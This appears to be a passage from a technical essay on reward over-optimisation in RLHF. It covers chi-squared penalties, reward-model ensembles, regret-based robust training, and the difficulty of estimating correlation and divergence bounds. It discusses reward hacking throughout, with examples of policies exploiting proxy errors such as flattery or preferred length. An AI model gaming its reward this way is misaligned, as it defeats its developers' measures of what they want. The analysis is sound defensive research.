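The KL row is exact for normal rewards, and the chi-squared row is exact as long as the adversary's weights stay non-negative. Doubling σ quadruples the penalty when the adversary's divergence is weighted by a fixed coefficient, but only doubles it when the divergence has a fixed limit.

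Here σ describes the uncertainty about one response's reward, whereas in the selection bound it describes how errors vary between responses. The penalty protects against p being too favourable; uncertainty about a reward does not by itself justify it. If p is right, a policy's expected true reward depends only on μ, and subtracting anything can only lead to a worse choice on average. Hahami and colleagues derive a version with a plus sign, μ + σ²/(2β), from a Bayesian account of RLHF.

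### Ensembles and shared errors

Developers often estimate p with an ensemble of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Thomas Coste and colleagues introduced three ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that the robust reward approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β goes to zero. When rewards are normally distributed, the robust reward is the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which matches the third rule.

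Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it −1. Then μ is 0.6 and σ is 0.8.

| β | Exact robust reward | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At β = 0.1, the normal formula gives a reward far below any score in the ensemble. The chi-squared version is 0.6 − 0.8√ρ, which falls to −1 at ρ = 4, where the adversary puts all its weight on the two critical models. For larger ρ, the exact worst case stays at −1. Hahami and colleagues, who report no experiments, still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles because a few scores give little information about the shape of p. With five models, even the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%.

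All these rules fail when the members share an error. If every member overrates a response by 3, the mean, the minimum and both robust rewards also rise by 3, whatever β or ρ is, while σ does not change. Optimisation makes this worse because it favours responses that all the members overrate. The members' disagreement therefore cannot replace the spread of the error in the selection bound.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models that performed alike on ordinary data gave very different rewards once a policy was optimised against one of them, so comparing several models exposed some errors. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, and they worked better when the members differed from pretraining onwards instead of only in fine-tuning. But some hacks survived because every member made similar mistakes. Different random seeds can remove errors due to chance in training, but if the annotators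 prefer longer answers, every member learns that preference.

### Regret instead of value

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Yikai Wang, Shang Liu and Jose Blanchet argue that worst-case value is the wrong criterion because it judges each policy under the reward function that is worst for that policy, even if every alternative would do as badly under that function. They instead minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the gap in value between a policy and the best policy under the same reward function.

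Their ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball over distributions of users' rewards. Since only mean rewards affect a policy's expected reward, this reduces to a budget for each prompt: the absolute errors of all possible responses may add up to at most δ. The two criteria then become

worst-case value = E_π[R̃] − δ · max over y of π(y)

worst-case regret = δ + max over y of {R̃(y) − δ·π(y)} − E_π[R̃]

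To minimise expected reward, the adversary uses its whole budget δ to lower the reward of the most likely response. To maximise regret, it can use the budget to raise the reward of a response that scores well but that the policy rarely gives. The policy that minimises worst-case regret gives each response other than the best-scoring one a probability of (R̃ − t)/δ if its score R̃ is above a threshold t, and zero otherwise. The best-scoring response gets the remaining probability.

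The earlier four-response example had proxy rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 0. The errors add up to 3, so a budget of δ = 3 is just large enough to include the true rewards.

| Criterion | Probabilities | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret | Value if the proxy is right | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Worst-case value | 0, 0, ½, ½ | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
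| Worst-case regret | 0, 0, ⅓, ⅔ | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 0.67 |

Dividing the probability equally among the top three responses has the same worst-case value as the second row. The regret criterion loses less reward when the proxy is right and more when the top response is an exploit. Wang and colleagues prove that it does at least as well as worst-case value whenever the true reward ranks responses in the same order as the proxy, a condition that over-optimisation usually breaks.

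They also compare the criteria when the mean absolute reward error is at most ε on some reference data. The regret under worst-case value is at most 2ε times the largest density ratio between the best policy and those data. The bound for the other criterion replaces this ratio with the largest difference in density ratio between the best policy and any plausible rival. This difference is small if the rivals favour the same responses as the best policy, but it can exceed the original ratio if a rival relies on responses that are rare in the data.

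The budget for each prompt, by contrast, does not depend on how often the reference policy gives a response. An exploit with a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁸ gets as much probability as a common response with the same proxy reward. Small errors on many responses also use up the budget quickly. If the proxy overrates a million long answers by 0.1 each, δ must be 100,000 to cover the errors, and with a budget that large, both criteria spread probability almost evenly over a very large set of responses.

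The training algorithm uses GRPO, which compares each response's score with the average for its small group of sampled responses. It adds a bonus for responses with a high R̃ − δπ. The budget grows with the KL divergence from the reference policy, but there is no KL penalty. A chi-squared penalty discourages responses whose probability has risen sharply, whereas this bonus can encourage a rare response if it scores well.

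Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on a small proxy reward model and measured its gains with a larger reward model, averaging over five runs. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives the highest gain on the larger reward model and the gain on the proxy at the same point.

| Method | Peak gain, larger model | Proxy gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, full method | 1.43 | 2.53 |
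| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Optimising worst-case value did worse than using no robust method, which supports the objection that it is too pessimistic, at least with this ambiguity set. Both ensembles also peaked below GRPO and PPO. But the simpler regret method fell short of GRPO too, so the full method's lead also depends on spreading the bonus over several responses and adjusting the budget. Wang and colleagues estimated the initial budget and tuned the remaining settings using the larger reward model, which also supplied the final scores. A developer who has only the proxy could not choose the settings or the stopping point this way.

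## What must be known for the bound to hold

Laidlaw and colleagues note that designers can test whether the bound of Theorem 5.1 is above zero, in which case the true reward must have risen. The test requires the proxy gain, which is easy to measure, and the correlation r and the divergence χ², which are harder to measure. It assumes that the errors have finite variance and that the reference policy has some chance of doing anything the optimised policy does.

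### Behaviour that the reference policy never shows

If the optimised policy does something that the reference policy never does, w is infinite there, which makes χ² infinite too. The correlation gives no information about such behaviour because it is an average over what the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues point out that their adversary can therefore make the true reward of an unvisited state-action pair arbitrarily low. One new action in a million steps is enough to void the guarantee. This problem is more serious with capable agents because they may find actions that nobody planned for.

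Designers can restore a guarantee if they know the lowest possible true reward, R_min. Suppose a policy spends a share m of its time on unvisited pairs. Its mean true reward is then at least

(1 − m) × (lower bound for the visited pairs) + m × R_min

Liu and colleagues made a similar correction when they evaluated policies for a simulated robot that waters tomatoes. If R_min is 100 standard deviations below the mean and m is 0.1%, the correction is about 0.1 standard deviations. In the traffic simulator, however, cars on a blocked ramp can wait indefinitely, so there is no R_min.

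Behaviour that is rare under the reference policy poses a milder version of the same problem. If the reference policy succeeds at a task with probability q, a chi-squared limit of δ caps the optimised policy's success probability at q + √(δq(1 − q)). With δ = 9, a success rate of 10% can rise to 100%, but a rate of 1% can rise only to 31%, and one in a million only to 0.3%.

A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this restriction severe and concludes that the method will probably be useful only when the reference policy is already capable. That is right for any fixed limit on χ², but the guarantee doesn't always need a small χ². Suppose the proxy marks answers as pass or fail, and training makes every passing answer more likely by the same factor. Then w is linear in the proxy reward, and the exact worst case is r times the proxy gain, however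 large χ² is. But if only one answer in a million passes, r depends almost entirely on whether those rare answers are correct. To measure r, designers must find some of them, which again requires a reference policy that produces them often enough.

One remedy is to widen the reference policy, for example by using a mixture that follows human demonstrations of a new behaviour in 10% of episodes. A policy that always follows the demonstrations then has w of at most 10 and χ² of at most 9. The designers must measure r under the mixture, so someone must also judge the true reward of the demonstrations.

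### Setting the correlation

Designers may be able to measure the true reward on a small sample. Liu and colleagues suggest computing the correlation there and using Fisher's z-transformation to get a confidence interval. For a sample correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.63 with 100 labelled samples and from 0.45 to 0.55 with 1,000.

The lower end is the safe choice, because the exact worst case rises with r for any policy with a positive proxy gain. Overestimating r can lead to certifying a policy that is hacking. In the earlier example with normally distributed proxy rewards, best-of-16 had a guaranteed true gain of 0.19 standard deviations at r = 0.8. If r is really 0.6, the true reward could fall by 0.57 standard deviations.

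Fisher's interval assumes roughly normal data, so it can miss the errors that matter most. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy equals it except on one response in 1,000, which the proxy overrates by 50. If these responses are otherwise typical, r is 0.53. A labelled sample of 400 usually contains none of them, and the sample correlation is then exactly 1. If training then raises the share of overrated responses to 10% and changes nothing else, the proxy gains 2.65 standard deviations, all of it from error. With r = 1, the bound guarantees a true gain of 2.65, but the actual gain is zero, which is also what the bound gives with the correct r.

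Using proxy scores to choose which responses to label reduces this risk. Proxy scores take little compute, so designers can score 100,000 responses, label more of the highest-scoring ones, and weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling. About 100 of those responses would be overrated, almost all of them near the top. The method fails only for exploits too rare to appear among the 100,000 responses.

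For a learned reward, held-out prediction error also gives a lower bound on r. Laidlaw and colleagues expect a reward model that generalises well to new data from the reference policy to correlate well with the true reward. If the model's mean squared error on that data is a fraction s of the true reward's variance, with s below 1, then r is at least √(1 − s). This follows because the best linear prediction from the proxy has an error of 1 − r² times the variance, and the proxy's own error cannot be smaller. For example, if s = 0.25, r is at least 0.87. Calculating s requires labels on the scale of the true reward, not just comparisons.

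So far, researchers have mostly set the penalty coefficient by grid search. Laidlaw and colleagues trained simulated agents and language models with a range of coefficients and reported the one that gave the highest true reward, a method Liu and colleagues call infeasible when the true reward is unknown. The theorem prescribes a coefficient of σ_proxy·√(1 − r²), so a coefficient of 0.1 times σ_proxy already corresponds to r = 0.995. Laidlaw and colleagues tried values down to 0.01 times σ_proxy, or 0.0001 times for language models, which are far below what the theorem prescribes for realistic correlations. Such small coefficients may work well in practice, but the theorem guarantees its result for them only if the proxy is almost perfect.

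Liu and colleagues trained policies with nine values of r and say they kept the value with the highest worst-case return. The table gives the true reward their method reached in four simulations: the tomato robot, the traffic simulator, a pandemic in which the policy sets lockdown rules, and insulin dosing for diabetes patients.

| r used in training | Tomatoes | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
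|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5.96 | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −1,428 | −18.48 | −169.3 |
| 0.3 | 7.68 | −750 | −19.27 | −118.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.38 | −1,034 | −13.75 | −125.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | −1,399 | −11.01 | −51.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | −1,337 | −11.05 | −48.2 |

None of the nine values of r beat the reference policy in all four simulations. When nothing is known about r, Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value, around 0.3 to 0.4. They base this advice on the tomato and traffic results, but in the other two simulations those values did worse than no training.

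The worst-case return is also a doubtful criterion for choosing r. It normally rises with the assumed r even for a fixed policy, so returns at different values of r are not comparable. In these four simulations, every policy trained with Liu and colleagues' method had a negative worst-case return at its own r, while the reference policy's is zero by definition. Exact optimisation would never give a negative return, because the reference policy was available, so the shortfall must come from imperfect training or errors in estimating χ². The selected policies improved the true reward in all four simulations, but the bound did not guarantee this.

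Liu and colleagues also propose a rule that does not require choosing a single r, though they do not test it. For each r, a policy's regret is the gap between its worst-case return and the best achievable worst-case return. The rule minimises the largest regret over all r. Because the best achievable worst-case return is never below the reference policy's, a largest regret of g means that the true reward can fall at most g below the reference level. Some reward hacking is still possible within this limit, and g could be large if the range of possible r is wide.

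### Estimating the divergence

Behaviours that are rare under the reference policy can account for almost all of χ², so estimates based on samples from that policy are usually far too low. Suppose training raises the probability of some behaviour from 1 in 10,000 to 10%. Then w is 1,000 for that behaviour and χ² is about 100. A sample of 1,000 reference responses has a 90% chance of containing no example of the behaviour. In that case the estimate of χ² is 0.01, and the factor √χ² in the bound is 0.1 instead of 10. With one example in the sample, the estimate is about 1,000. These occasional high estimates offset the low ones, so the estimates are right on average.

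A worst-case loss computed from a sample is also too low on average. Levy and colleagues prove that for losses between 0 and B, the average shortfall with n samples is at most of order B·√((1 + δ/2)·log n/n). With δ = 100 and n = 1,000, this is 0.59B times a constant factor.

Sampling from the optimised policy gives a better estimate of the coverage coefficient, 1 + χ², than sampling from the reference policy. The coefficient is the mean of w under the optimised policy, and a behaviour that makes up 10% of that policy's responses appears about 100 times in 1,000 samples. For a language model, designers can compute w for each response by dividing its probability under the optimised model by its probability under the reference model. They can't do this for an agent's occupancy measure, which also depends on the environment's dynamics. Laidlaw et al. and Liu et al. therefore estimate w with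 a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the two policies' state-action pairs. If the reference sample contains no example of a behaviour, the discriminator cannot distinguish a w of 1,000 from a w of 100,000.

Liu and colleagues prove that the mean absolute error of the estimated w, measured under the reference policy, shrinks like n^(−1/4) in the number of samples n, apart from a term for how finely the proof approximates the set of possible discriminators. The training loss is accurate to about 1/√n and controls the square of the error in log w, so taking the square root gives n^(−1/4). Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many samples.

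The theorem assumes that the discriminator can represent the true w and that w lies between two positive constants, which excludes unvisited pairs. Even when the mean error in w is small, the error in χ² can be large. In the example above, estimating w as 0.9 instead of 1,000 on the rare behaviour adds 0.1 to the mean absolute error but lowers the estimate of χ² by about 100.

A better estimator would not remove the difficulty either. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) shows that, for two unknown distributions on a finite set where the ratio w of the first to the second is at most u, reliable estimation of χ² needs many more than u² samples from the first and many more than u³ from the second. If the set is large, it needs still more from the second. For u = 1,000, these thresholds are a million samples from the optimised policy and a billion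 from the reference policy, ignoring constant factors.

Designers can avoid estimating χ² by building the policy so that χ² has a known upper limit. For best-of-N, the formula derived earlier gives this limit, whatever the responses are. Rejection sampling that accepts a draw with probability w/M keeps χ² at or below M − 1. Best-of-N also works for agents if the system can run N whole episodes in a simulator and keep the best, because the χ² of the occupancy measure is then no larger than that of the episodes. An agent that acts in the world usually can't do this because it has only one attempt.

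### Long responses

The density ratio w of a response is the product of its tokens' density ratios. If the tokens are independent, the mean of w² under the reference policy, which equals 1 + χ², is also a product over tokens, while KL is a sum. The product formula also holds when the tokens depend on each other, as long as the next token has the same χ² in every context.

The table assumes a χ² of 0.01 per token, which is a KL divergence of about 0.005 per token when shifts are small. If proxy rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy, the proxy gain is at most √(2·KL) standard deviations. The last column gives the lowest correlation at which Theorem 5.1 could certify even a policy with that maximum gain.

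| Tokens | χ² | √χ² | KL | Largest proxy gain | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.70 | 1.31 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 144 | 12.0 | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 145 | 5.0 | 3.16 | 0.9998 |

A barely noticeable shift in each token therefore makes the bound useless for a long answer. Keeping χ² at 1 over 500 tokens would require a limit of 0.0014 per token. Length also makes χ² harder to estimate from the optimised policy's responses, because the mean of w grows much faster than the median. At 500 tokens, the median is about 12 and the mean is 145. At 1,000 tokens, the median is about 150 and the mean is 21,000.

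The bound is loose because it allows for errors that depend on the exact combination of all 500 tokens. Real errors often depend on simpler features. If the proxy's error depends only on whether a response flatters the user, only the change in the rate of flattery matters. When that rate rises from 2% to 20%, the relevant χ² is 1.65, however long the responses are. This bound is much tighter, but designers must know which features the errors depend on. If they leave one out, the guarantee no longer holds.

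Agents in some environments benefit similarly. For example, different sequences of actions can lead to the same traffic conditions, so the occupancy measure can have a small χ² even when the probabilities of whole sequences have changed greatly. A language model benefits little from this because its state is the entire text so far.

### Repeated rounds

Developers often train in rounds, starting each round from the policy the last one produced. If that policy also becomes the new reference policy, the old value of r no longer applies. In the four-response example, where the proxy overrates only the response it scores highest, r was 0.135 under the original reference policy, and training with a chi-squared penalty with λ = 0.75 raised the true reward. Under the resulting policy, r is −0.66, so a second round with the same proxy can only lower the true reward.

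Limiting the shift in each round also does not limit the total shift. Taking the best of four responses, each already the best of four, is the same as taking the best of 16. Each round's policy has a χ² divergence of 1.29 from the previous one, but the divergence from the original policy is 7.26 after two rounds and 31.3 after three.

The usual reply is to update the reward model. A comment under the post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests that errors may stay smaller than differences in true reward if the reward model is as capable as the policy and keeps learning from new data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of updating in simulations with a gold-standard reward model. Over-optimisation shrank as the proxy reward models improved, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and over-optimisation never disappeared.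 Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust option, though it left less room for optimisation.

Restarting also reduces the labelling needed to measure r. The reference policy stays the same, so designers can reuse their true-reward labels for its responses and score those responses with each new proxy. They should not train reward models on these labels, because a proxy fitted to them would appear more accurate than it is.
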